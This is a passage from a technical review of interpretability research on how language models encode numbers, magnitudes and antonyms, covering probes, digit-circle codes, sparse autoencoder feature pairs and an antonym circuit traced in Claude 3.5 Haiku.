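Cacioli attributes this spacing to small numbers being far more common than large ones in text, so a model gains more from telling 3 from 4 than from telling 703 from 704. Among six million numbers from web pages, frequency declined with size, as expected. Llama had the same spacing before its instruction training, which suggests that the spacing comes from learning to predict text. But Cacioli did not train a model on text with a different distribution of numbers, so the evidence for this explanation is only correlational.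 Cacioli also points out that any smooth compression would give similar rank correlations, and claims only that the distances are compressed, not that the model stores a logarithm.

Whether a model's number encoding looks logarithmic or linear can depend on the method used to analyse it. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reduced the activations for numbers near successive powers of ten to one dimension, using both principal component analysis, which ignores the numbers' values, and partial least squares, which finds the direction that varies most closely with those values. They then measured the factor by which the step between neighbouring powers of ten grew from one to the next. A factor of 1 means equal steps, as on a logarithmic scale, and a factor of 10 means linear spacing.

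| Model | Growth factor, principal components | Growth factor, partial least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |

Mistral's encoding looks almost exactly logarithmic by one method and closer to linear by the other, though the figure of 14.87 is very imprecise. Partial least squares searches for a direction that matches the raw values, and among thousands of dimensions it can often find one that is less compressed.

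AlQuabeh and colleagues also replaced the numbers with random letters that took up the same number of tokens. In Llama-2, principal component analysis ordered the letter strings much less well than the numbers, with rank correlations of 0.45 for the letters and 0.97 for the numbers. In Mistral, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.96, so some of its apparent number line may reflect the length of the numerals.

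### Comparing quantities, and the trouble with units

If models use these representations, they should compare quantities more accurately when the ratio between them is larger. Cacioli asked models which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", stood for the larger quantity. Llama was correct 78.5% of the time, Mistral 74.8% and Qwen 83.9%. Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger number was 5% greater to 89.2% when it was three times as great. This implies that Llama can reliably compare numbers that differ by at least about 20%, a threshold within the human range, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 36%. The estimate for Qwen was 18%, with an even wider interval. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

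Llama and Mistral did no better than chance (50%) when comparing durations and distances. Llama scored 47.9% on durations and 49.7% on distances, and Mistral scored 47.1% and 50.0%. Yet the logarithmic spacing was about as clear for these domains as for numbers. Cacioli takes this as evidence that a model can have the geometry without being able to use it.

A more ordinary explanation for the chance accuracy is that the models may just have failed to convert between units. The questions mixed units, so a model might have to decide whether a year is longer than 200 days, which requires a conversion as well as a comparison. Cacioli found that activations for the same quantity in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than activations for different quantities in the same unit. The registered plan was to switch to a single unit if this happened, but Cacioli did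 not, reasoning that the switch would not have changed the verdict on the main behavioural hypothesis.

Mixed units also weaken the evidence about how models space durations and distances. Each duration was given in a natural unit, such as seconds for short ones and days for long ones. Activations that only grouped durations by unit would reproduce some of the logarithmic order. The evidence for a logarithmic scale is stronger for numbers, which have no unit.

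The wording of the questions matters too. Mistral scored exactly 50% on comparisons of plain numerals because it favoured one answer position, and Cacioli concludes that it cannot use magnitude to choose an answer. But in another experiment in the study, both models answered plain-numeral comparisons almost perfectly, at 97.6% and 99.4%. Yuchi and colleagues similarly found that Llama-2 and an earlier Mistral model, given one worked example, tended to choose whichever position had held the correct answer in the example. The seven open models they tested scored only 50 to 70% on comparisons between ordinary and scientific notation. Probes trained on the same models' activations identified the larger number 93 to 99% of the time, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the information is missing.

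### Moving activations along the magnitude direction

To test whether the models use the magnitude direction, Cacioli trained a probe for log magnitude on the 26 numbers. While the models compared numbers, Cacioli added multiples of the probe's direction to the activations and recorded how much the probability of each answer changed. Ten random directions served as the control.

The registered test failed. Its success measure required 75%, and Llama reached 51.5% and Mistral 43.0%. These were the plain-numeral questions that both models answered almost perfectly, so there was little room for the answers to change. Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with questions of the "three dozen" kind:

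| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Size relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 times |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.22 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.29 times |

The paper gives two figures for Llama's layer 23, but only 0.011 fits its ratio of 1.22. In Llama, the direction had the most effect at an early layer, where the logarithmic spacing was weaker. At layer 23, where the spacing was clearest, it had barely more effect than a random direction. Cacioli suggests that early layers hold magnitude in a form the model uses for comparison, while late layers arrange it for predicting the next word. Yuchi and colleagues offer some indirect support, finding that probe performance at the first three layers correlated with accuracy on spoken comparisons across their seven models.

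The evidence for this division is weak, however. Even Llama's larger effect was a change of less than 3 percentage points, and the contrast in Mistral, 2.85 against 2.29, is small. Timing could also explain the pattern. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that in a Llama model, information about the two numbers in an addition reaches the final token at around layer 15. If comparisons work similarly, changing a numeral's own token at layer 23 would be too late to affect the answer, regardless of how the model uses magnitude.

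The probe's perfect fit to all 26 values at every layer is also weak evidence, because an activation in Llama or Mistral has 4,096 dimensions, and a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any 26 values. For example, suppose a probe must map the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to 7, −2 and 100. The weights (7, −2, 100) do this exactly, and would do so even if the three values were arbitrary, such as house numbers. The same probe gives a meaningless 49 for a new activation of (0, 0.5, 0.5).

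A linear probe can perfectly fit any 26 values to 26 activations in 4,096 dimensions, unless some of the activations are linear combinations of others. Infinitely many directions then fit the values equally well, including some with little connection to magnitude. A perfect fit therefore cannot show that a layer encodes magnitude, or which layer encodes it best.

Cacioli recognised this and also checked the direction in which the 26 averages varied most, which correlated above .80 with log magnitude too. This check is more informative because finding that direction does not require the values. But the random directions are still a weak control. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the differences between the numbers' activations, so any direction built from those activations might have a larger effect. A stricter control would train the probe on the same activations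 with the values shuffled.

### Digit-by-digit codes

The mistakes that models make in arithmetic suggest a different account, in which they encode numbers digit by digit. Asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that about 80% of Llama 3 8B's errors in such sums affected a single digit, often not the last. If the model added rough magnitudes, its errors should cluster around the right answer.

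The same pattern appeared when Llama compared numbers that differed in one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 92% of the time when the hundreds digit differed, 97% for tens and 94% for units. On any number line, a difference in the hundreds should be much easier to detect than a difference in the units.

Levy and Geva propose that the model stores each digit separately as a point on a circle. Digit t in base 10 has the coordinates

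(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so that 9 is next to 0 and 5 is opposite it. They trained one such probe per digit on 1,800 numbers and tested the probes on 200 others. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, they succeeded less than 20% of the time. Probes for the whole value on one large circle were exactly right in under 1% of cases.

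They also changed the digits while the model was running. Reversing a point through the centre of its circle adds 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so reversing the tens digit of 375 turns the 7 into a 2 and should give 325. When Llama completed "375 + 0 =", this kind of reversal produced exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time and came close about half the time. A change along a linear magnitude direction produced the intended number in under 1% of cases. That comparison favours digits, since an approximate direction would rarely land on exactly 325. The digit result still shows that the model uses something close to what the probes detect. They had to multiply the reversed components by 19, however, to get a strong enough effect.

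Cacioli's controls do not rule out this code, because they measure how many digits a number has, not which digits they are. The study used 17 numbers from 10 upwards, and all of them except the number 15 end in zero, so it could hardly reveal a separate code for the last digit. Cacioli planned to search for repeating patterns only if the logarithmic and similar theories fitted badly. They fitted well, so Cacioli did not run the search.

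### Numbers as strings

A numeral is also a piece of text, and this affects how similar models judge two numbers to be. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and with edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one numeral into the other (1 for 100 and 200). Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together 73%. Labelling the numerals in the prompt as integers or as strings moved the ratings toward one measure or the other, but both measures still influenced the ratings.

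A probe was trained to read the logarithmic distance between two numbers from Llama-3.1-8B's activations. Its output had a correlation of .92 with logarithmic distance and .39 with edit distance. Some correlation with edit distance is unavoidable, because numbers such as 911 and 912 are close by both measures.

The digits used to write a number can also affect a model's decisions. In one scenario, the models needed a chemical at about 785 parts per million and had to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. The tube at 791 is closer, but 685 shares two digits with 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of such cases with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so in less than 0.5% of cases.

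### From templates to ordinary text

Yuchi and colleagues' nearly perfect probe worked on questions with a fixed format. When they trained and tested probes on numerals in scientific papers, the R² in Mistral-7B fell to 0.51 and the typical error rose to 19%. They suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different parts of the activation.

Even within the fixed format, a probe trained on either ordinary or scientific notation did poorly on the other, with an R² of 0.56 one way and 0.34 the other. A probe trained on both notations did well on both. Training on both can therefore find a direction they share, but training on only one does not reliably find it.

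*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026), a workshop paper, reports similar results with web pages. Its probes predicted the order of magnitude of numbers in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. R² was above 0.93 on the training data, but between 0.54 and 0.69 on new data at the best layers. In the larger Gemma, R² on new data became negative at deeper layers. The probes overfit even with thousands of examples, and held-out data could expose this, but with only 26 values there would have been few to hold out.

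Bassi and Tomar also averaged the activations for each order of magnitude, from single digits up to hundreds of millions. Capturing 90% of the variation between these averages took four or five dimensions, so they did not lie along a single line, and they showed no clear progression from small to large. Replacing the three most important dimensions with those of a different-sized number greatly reduced the probes' accuracy. This shows where the information is, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the change affected what the models wrote.

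These results limit what we can conclude from Cacioli's correlations. Averaging over five plain sentences removes most of the effect of context, so the logarithmic spacing describes numbers more or less in isolation. In ordinary text, a price, a page number and a population may differ in many ways besides magnitude.

### Does the spread grow with the number?

Context is also central to a second study by Cacioli, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), which tests the activations from the Weber's-law study for scalar variability. Scalar variability means that the spread of estimates grows in proportion to the quantity being estimated, as it often does in people and animals. For example, if their estimates of 10 are typically off by 1, their estimates of 100 are typically off by 10.

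A model computes the same activation each time it reads the same sentence, so it has no noise in the usual sense. Cacioli used the spread of each number's activations across the five carrier sentences as a substitute and fitted it with

spread ∝ nᵅ

where n is the number. An exponent α of 1 would mean that the spread grows tenfold whenever the number does. Instead, α was slightly negative at all 16 layers in Mistral and in both the original and the instruction-trained Llama, averaging between −0.03 and −0.05. Along the main magnitude axis alone, it was between −0.09 and −0.21. At −0.19, the figure for the instruction-trained Llama, the spread shrinks by about a third for each tenfold increase in the number.

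Cacioli calls this the opposite of scalar variability, but an exponent of 1 seems the wrong standard for activations already on a roughly logarithmic scale. On such a scale a fixed distance stands for a fixed ratio, so a constant spread (α = 0) would already mean errors proportional to the number. By this reasoning, an exponent of −0.19 implies that errors still grow with the number, but by about 6.5-fold for each tenfold increase rather than the tenfold that scalar variability predicts.

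Five sentences are too few to estimate the spread for any one number well. The consistency across layers and models is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring layers share much of their content and two of the three models are versions of the same Llama. A number's frequency in web text also correlated with its spread at about .84. Cacioli suggests that common numbers appear in more varied contexts, in which case the result would reflect the text more than the precision of a number sense.

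### Which accounts are compatible

The same activation can encode a number's logarithmic magnitude, its separate digits and its spelling. Distances between activations mostly reflect whichever component varies most, while a trained probe can pick out a much smaller one. Suppose one coordinate is ten times the base-10 logarithm of a number, which puts 1 at 0, 10 at 10, 100 at 20 and 110 at 20.4. Two more coordinates place the tens digit on a circle of radius 1, where neighbouring digits are about 0.6 apart. The distance from 1 to 10 is then about 10, and the distance from 100 to 110 is about 0.7. Representational similarity analysis would find logarithmic spacing, even though a circular probe would recover the tens digit perfectly.

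Levy and Geva accept that models may also encode numbers in ways other than digit by digit. Their failure to read exact values from a single representation is also consistent with a direction for rough magnitude, since an estimate with a 2% error can distinguish 50 from 500 even though it is useless for addition.

Other studies describe numbers as combinations of waves. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers identifies the last digit, while one that repeats every 1,000 changes slowly and gives an approximate size. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier work in which one type of model component used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and another used fast waves for remainders. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found strong signals in Llama for waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 20 numbers. However, clear wave patterns do not guarantee that a probe can find the remainders. *Convergent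 Evolution* (2026) describes a network whose number vectors had such patterns, but other variation hid the remainders from a probe.

If a model encoded numbers only as waves of fixed length, the distance between two numbers in its activations would depend only on the difference between them, so 1 and 10 would be exactly as far apart as 101 and 110. If the logarithmic spacing in Cacioli's distances is real, the activations must contain something besides the waves.

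The stronger claims do conflict. The overall distances between activations cannot be both even and logarithmic over a range as wide as 1 to 1,000, though they can look even over a short stretch such as 100 to 110, where a logarithmic curve is almost straight. Llama's accuracy on questions such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight" also rose with the ratio between the two numbers, which should not happen if models use digits instead of magnitudes, as Levy and Geva sometimes suggest.

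Those two results may differ only because the tasks differ. A model can compare 121 with 171 digit by digit, but "three dozen" contains no digits. A direct test would be to give the same model the same pairs of quantities in numerals and in words, and to change the digit code and the magnitude direction separately in each form.

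## Evidence from sparse autoencoders: one feature for both poles, or two

Antonym axes and probes require the researcher to choose a scale first, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns from the activations alone. It is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then inspect the text that activates each feature. Most sparse autoencoders can't represent a line from cold to hot with a single feature that is positive for hot and negative for cold, because the weights are never negative.

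### Why most features have no negative side

The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix of weights and adds an offset, which gives one number per feature. An activation function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that feature's decoder vector and adds up the results:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature values and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most values in f at zero.

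Three activation functions are common. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, JumpReLU zeroes everything below a positive threshold, and TopK keeps only the k largest numbers. If the encoder produces 3, −5, 1 and −0.5 for four features, TopK with k = 2 keeps the 3 and the 1 and discards the −5, even though −5 is furthest from zero. A feature whose decoder vector v points toward hot can therefore add 2v or 10v to the reconstruction, but never −v, which would point toward cold.

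Sparsity doesn't require feature values to be non-negative. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives all three functions as one step of a standard method for finding sparse codes. In each case, a separate condition makes the values non-negative, and dropping it can still leave most features at zero. Classical sparse coding, which sparse autoencoders build on, allowed negative values.

### One line, three values

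Suppose activations have a single dimension x, with cold text at −2, text unrelated to temperature at 0 and hot text at +2. Two non-negative features can encode these activations: a hot feature, max(x, 0), with decoder vector +1, and a cold feature, max(−x, 0), with decoder vector −1. One signed feature with decoder vector +1 can also encode them.

| x | Hot feature | Cold feature | Reconstruction from the two | Signed feature | Reconstruction from the one |
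|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 2 | 0 | 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = +2 | +2 | +2 |

In this example, the decoder vectors of the hot and cold features have a cosine of −1, so the features form an antipodal pair. The dictionary has two entries for a single line in the model's activation space.

A single non-negative feature could also encode all three values if the decoder's offset were −2 instead of 0. Feature values of 0, 2 and 4 would then reconstruct −2, 0 and +2. But this feature would be active on neutral text, and many autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the total size of their feature values. If the three values are equally common, the average total is 2 for the single feature and about 1.3 for the pair, so the pair incurs a smaller penalty.

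### When theory predicts a pair

Dorrell (2026) solves the one-dimensional case in general in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. The analysis idealises training by choosing the best non-negative feature values directly instead of computing them with an encoder. For data on a line, the best dictionary never needs more than two features, and if it uses two, their decoder vectors point in opposite directions.

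When the penalty is small, the best offset is the median of the data. If more than half of the data sits at one extreme, the median is there too, and one feature can represent the rest. Otherwise there is data on both sides of the median, and the dictionary needs two features, one for each side. In Dorrell's summary, a variable gets one feature if it is active less than half the time and two if it is active more often.

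A signed temperature line should split into two features, however rarely text mentions temperature. Dorrell counts a variable as inactive when it is at its lowest value, and a sentence that doesn't mention temperature, such as one about tax law, sits in the middle of the line. Suppose that 98% of tokens are at 0, 1% at −2 and 1% at +2. The median is 0, which is not an extreme, so the theory predicts a pair. The average total of the feature values is 0.04 for the pair and 2 for a single feature with its offset at the cold end. The one-feature case fits quantities that are usually absent, such as the amount of French in a text.

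According to Dorrell, an optimal dictionary cannot contain a feature that is active only when another one is. For example, it cannot have both a "labrador" feature and a "dog" feature that is active for every dog, because every labrador is a dog. The same would apply to a hot feature and a general temperature feature. The dictionary can replace the general feature with specific ones, or keep it but make it zero whenever the hot feature is active. A search for a feature that responds to both "scalding" and "icy" could therefore fail even if the model represents temperature as a topic.

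Real autoencoders appear to obey this constraint. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in an autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found no violations on the kind of text used in training. Violations did appear on French, German and code, so it is possible to fail the test. The prediction about pairs has less support because it concerns data that vary along only one line, whereas real activations vary in thousands of dimensions.

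### Pairs among features that are active all the time

Antipodal pairs do occur in practice. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. Most of their work concerns Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They gave each feature i an antipodality score:

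sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of [cos(encoderᵢ, encoderⱼ) × cos(decoderᵢ, decoderⱼ)]

If another feature's encoder and decoder vectors have cosines of −0.95 and −0.98, respectively, with those of feature i, the product is 0.93. A feature roughly perpendicular to all others scores close to 0. Two nearly identical features would also score highly, because the product of two positive cosines is positive, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates.

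The score rose strongly with the share of tokens on which a feature was active. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held for both GPT-2 and Gemma, for both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and across layers.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features are an accident of training. They removed the directions of the dense features from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense features than one trained after the removal of an equal number of ordinary features, so the directions come from the model. The autoencoder splits them into two halves, since according to Dorrell the pairs disappear when features can take negative values.

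But few of these lines resemble size or temperature. Sun and colleagues found features for a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, parts of speech, the first letter of the next word and the uncertainty of the model's prediction. Some pairs have opposite vectors but don't seem to stand for any particular pair of opposites. At layer 12, one pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model toward each member of such pairs and asked another language model which member's examples the output resembled. For the eleven pairs with the best results, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

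The link between density and pairing may also not be evidence about hot and cold. Temperature words make up far less than 10% of ordinary text, and rarer features tended to score lower. But most rare features represent things with no opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Hebrew script, and these would dominate any average. The correlation would therefore look much the same whether or not the few rare features with opposites came in pairs.

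### Do features for opposite words have opposite vectors?

A more direct test is to pick features whose labels are opposites, such as happiness and sadness, and compare their decoder vectors. For twenty such pairs in Gemma Scope, at layers 10 and 20, the average cosine similarity is close to that of randomly chosen pairs. The same is true of the encoder vectors.

Searching for pairs of features with opposite decoder vectors works no better. At layer 10, the most opposite pair has a cosine of −0.99, but one feature's label is about titles that contain "Great" and the other's is about converting measurements. At layer 20, the labels of an equally opposite pair are about the beginnings of texts and technical jargon. These are probably dense features like those Sun and colleagues describe, with labels that make them sound more specific than they are.

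The evidence is informal, covers only twenty pairs, and depends on automatically generated labels, which may not match what a feature does when someone steers with it. Even if every label is right, a cosine near zero doesn't rule out a signed scale in the model.

To see why, take the earlier example of a signed temperature line with a separate topic component, where hot was at (2, 3), cold at (2, −3) and lukewarm at (2, 0). Dorrell shows that with several dimensions and enough features, the best dictionary assigns one feature to each ray that runs from the offset to the data. Since most text is unrelated to temperature, the offset is at (0, 0), and the dictionary gets one feature for hot, one for cold and one for lukewarm. It prefers this to a topic feature and a position feature because the feature value for hot is then √13, or about 3.6, instead of 2 + 3 = 5. The cosine between the hot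 and cold features depends on how large the topic component is:

| What the model has | Hot | Cold | Cosine between the two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed line only | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | −1 |
| Signed line and topic component of 2 | (2, 3) | (2, −3) | −0.38 |
| Signed line and topic component of 4 | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | +0.28 |
| Two independent detectors | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 |

The first three models have exactly the same scale, so an average near zero over twenty pairs of opposites is compatible with signed lines, independent detectors or a mixture of the two. But it counts against the simplest account, in which hot and cold text differ from unrelated text only by moving in opposite directions along a line.

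*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports a similarly disappointing initial search for parallelograms among autoencoder features, which found mostly noise. Four features would form a parallelogram if, for example, the step from "cold" to "hot" had the same direction and length as the step from "freezing" to "boiling". The poor result is partly due to the model itself, since sets of related words were also typically far from forming parallelograms in the activations of Gemma 2 2B.

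This conflicts less with the antonym studies than it seems to. Those studies averaged nine or ten differences for each axis. Comparing one hot feature with one cold feature involves no averaging, so anything else that distinguishes the two words is not canceled out.

### Features that can go negative

Zhu and colleagues propose the AbsTopK autoencoder, which keeps the k numbers furthest from zero, whatever their sign. With k = 2, it keeps −5 and 3 from the list 3, −5, 1 and −0.5. They illustrate a two-sided feature with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

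Most of their evidence is about performance. They steered two models toward safer behaviour, then measured safety with HarmBench (a set of harmful requests) and general ability with MMLU (a set of exam questions). Higher scores are better on both. The table gives the results at one layer of each model.

| Model and layer | Test | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
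| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |

AbsTopK did slightly better than the non-negative autoencoders and about as well as the difference in means, which requires labelled examples. This result is useful for steering but provides little evidence about scales. A feature can steer well toward refusing harmful requests whether or not its negative side means the opposite, and "man" and "woman" are two categories with no degrees between them.

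*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder in which one feature can represent both poles of a scale. The paper's motivating example is a scale from "pressure too low" to "pressure too high". The activation function has a dead zone around zero, where the feature is off. Outside that zone, the feature takes a positive or negative value along the same decoder vector. If a share p of all features came in opposite pairs, a dictionary of H features could shrink to H(1 − p/2), which is half its original size if every feature has a partner.

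They trained a sign-aware autoencoder with 16,384 features and a non-negative one with 32,768, on activations from three points in a middle layer of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The sign-aware autoencoder reconstructed the activations about as well, with R² within 0.025 in all six comparisons. This is weak evidence that most features are halves of pairs, because many features in the non-negative autoencoder were unused. In one comparison, about 74% of them never activated, which left some 8,600 in use, compared with more than 16,000 in the sign-aware autoencoder.

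Between 4% and 77% of the sign-aware features, depending on the model and the location in it, took both positive and negative values often enough to measure. Judges in a blinded audit could seldom name an opposition between a feature's positive and negative sides, and they found oppositions no more often in nearly antipodal pairs of features from a non-negative autoencoder. One sign-aware feature in Pythia had "Parent Revolution" on one side and media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other. Training can evidently save space by using one feature for two unrelated concepts that seldom occur together.

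When Wieciech and colleagues intervened on a single signed feature, it moved the model's output in two opposite directions, while a pair of "opposite" non-negative features did not. This is good evidence that both sides of a direction can affect the output, even when neither side has an obvious name.

A sign-aware autoencoder can also fail to represent real opposites with a single feature. In a toy test with known antipodal pairs, it learned one feature per pair when only one pair was active in each example. When two or more were active, it learned a single feature for fewer than 5% of pairs. Ordinary text can involve several scales at once. For example, a sentence about a large dog in a cold house involves both size and temperature, along with everything else the model represents about it.

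### A correct axis that is blind on one side

An autoencoder may also learn the right axis but respond to only one end of it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy model with 32 known features and 8 dimensions. The model represents 22 of the features, some of them in pairs at opposite ends of one axis. Bal trained a TopK autoencoder on the model's activations and matched each true feature to the decoder vector with the highest absolute cosine similarity.

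For two of the true features, the matching autoencoder feature was nearly identical in direction (cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998) but never activated in 500 examples that contained the true one. In both cases, its decoder vector pointed toward the opposite member of the pair, and it activated every time that member was present. Removing the autoencoder feature had no effect on the member it did not activate for, but forcing it to a negative value produced that member strongly. This changed the intended output 310 times as much as the other outputs on average in one case and 203 times as much in the other.

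A feature for "hot" could have a vector that points exactly along the temperature direction and still have zero activation on "freezing", just as it does on text about tax law. Someone monitoring the feature would conclude that the text about freezing had nothing to do with temperature, even though subtracting the feature's vector from an activation would push the model toward cold.

Bal concludes that the autoencoder learned one feature for each shared line, but the matching procedure could have overlooked a second. If a second feature pointed toward the missed member with a cosine of 0.99, the procedure would still have chosen the one with an absolute cosine of 0.9997, even though the second was the one that responded to that member. With 128 features available for 22 true ones, such a second feature is quite likely, and Dorrell's theory would predict it. Either way, a high absolute cosine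 doesn't show that a feature responds to a concept.

The toy results come from one training run for each autoencoder. Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, lowering the threshold for a match to a cosine of 0.5. Only seven concepts met this threshold, and one of the seven matched features never activated for its concept. A single feature was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

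### What a split or missing feature implies

If a dictionary contains a hot feature and a cold feature with opposite vectors, the split comes from the autoencoder, because feature activations can't be negative and so it takes two features to cover both sides of a neutral point. The line along which both vectors lie is a property of the model, but we would still have to check that it tracks temperature, since features with opposite vectors often don't have opposite meanings.

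If the hot and cold features don't point in opposite directions, the dictionary can't settle the geometry. The average activations for lukewarm, warm and cool text are more informative here, because they are measured directly and don't depend on which description gave the autoencoder the lowest training loss.

A missing feature is even weaker evidence. The dictionary may have separate features for hot and cold instead of a general temperature feature. Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary can leave out a direction and treat it as error if the direction varies widely enough while each of the dictionary's features is off. Fitting a probe to temperature and testing it on new text is a better way to find out whether the model has the direction than searching a list of feature labels.

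Researchers could learn more by training a non-negative and a signed autoencoder on the same activations and checking whether the hot and cold features merge into one. Merging is natural if temperature lies on a signed line. If the model has two independent detectors, merging requires more active features, because hot text at (3, 0) needs only one when hot and cold are separate, but two when they share the direction (1, −1). A failure to merge would mean little, given the toy results of Wieciech and colleagues. A merged feature would be good evidence for a scale only if it were also near zero for lukewarm tea and moderately positive for warm tea, since a feature that represented two unrelated concepts would not be expected to show this pattern.

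## Evidence from circuits: how models produce opposites in several languages

A dictionary of features can show that a model represents hot and cold, but not how it produces "cold" when asked for the opposite of "hot". To find out how, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected components that together produce one behaviour. The most detailed account of a circuit for opposites traces how a model gets from "small" to "large", and it suggests that the model can use much the same steps in English, French and Chinese.

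### From "small" to "large" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced how it completes the prompt

The opposite of "small" is "

and the same prompt in French and Chinese.

Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. It is called cross-layer because a feature that reads from layer 5, for example, can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the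 final answer, dropped the features with little influence, and grouped the rest by meaning.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* divides the task of giving the opposite of "small" into an operand (small), an operation (antonym) and a language. In early layers, features on the word "small" respond to the size aspect of its meaning. The rest of the circuit is mostly at the last token, the opening quotation mark, where the model produces its answer. In the first few layers at that token, some features track the language, for example by responding to quotation marks that open in French text. Antonym features become active in the middle layers and activate features that promote words for "large". The language features help to select the word in the right language.

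Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of these were influential enough to be kept after pruning on all three, so the other 10 were active on every prompt but not clearly important to each one.

The French version also contains a weaker group of features that predict size words in general, rather than words for either pole. This suggests that the model gets from "small" to "large" partly through the topic of size.

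The explanation is weakest at the step from the antonym features to "large". These features seem to work by changing which tokens the attention heads draw on, but the method keeps the attention pattern fixed from the original run, so it can't be used to trace what caused that pattern. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their approach. They also estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are among the successes.

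### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

The transcoder only approximates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit in the model itself. They suppressed one group of features and inserted another they had recorded on a different prompt.

| Part of the task | Where the features are | Replacement | What the model then produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last token, middle layers | Synonym features for antonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
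| Operand | The word "small", early layers | Heat features for size features | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Last token, first few layers | One language's features for another's | The antonym of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they worked in the French and Chinese ones too.

Swapping the operation required unnaturally strong synonym features. The researchers set them to six times their strength in the synonym prompt, and the answer changed at about four times their strength in that prompt in all three languages. An intervention this strong could easily disrupt a model, but disruption alone would be unlikely to produce a suitable synonym in Chinese. The researchers had also fixed the groups and their labels before measuring the effects, so they could not choose the labels to fit the results.

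The synonym and antonym operations have opposite effects on the answer, but the model doesn't seem to represent one as the reverse of the other. Every synonym feature's encoder vector had a positive dot product with every antonym feature's, and even the lowest dot product between their decoder vectors was only slightly negative.

Changing the language late in a model seems to be harder. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, replaced language features in the last layers of small models. This moved the word in the target language much higher in the model's ranking of possible next words, but ranking it first usually took further changes. The early language features in Haiku may have been more effective because later layers could still act on them, though the two experiments also used different models.

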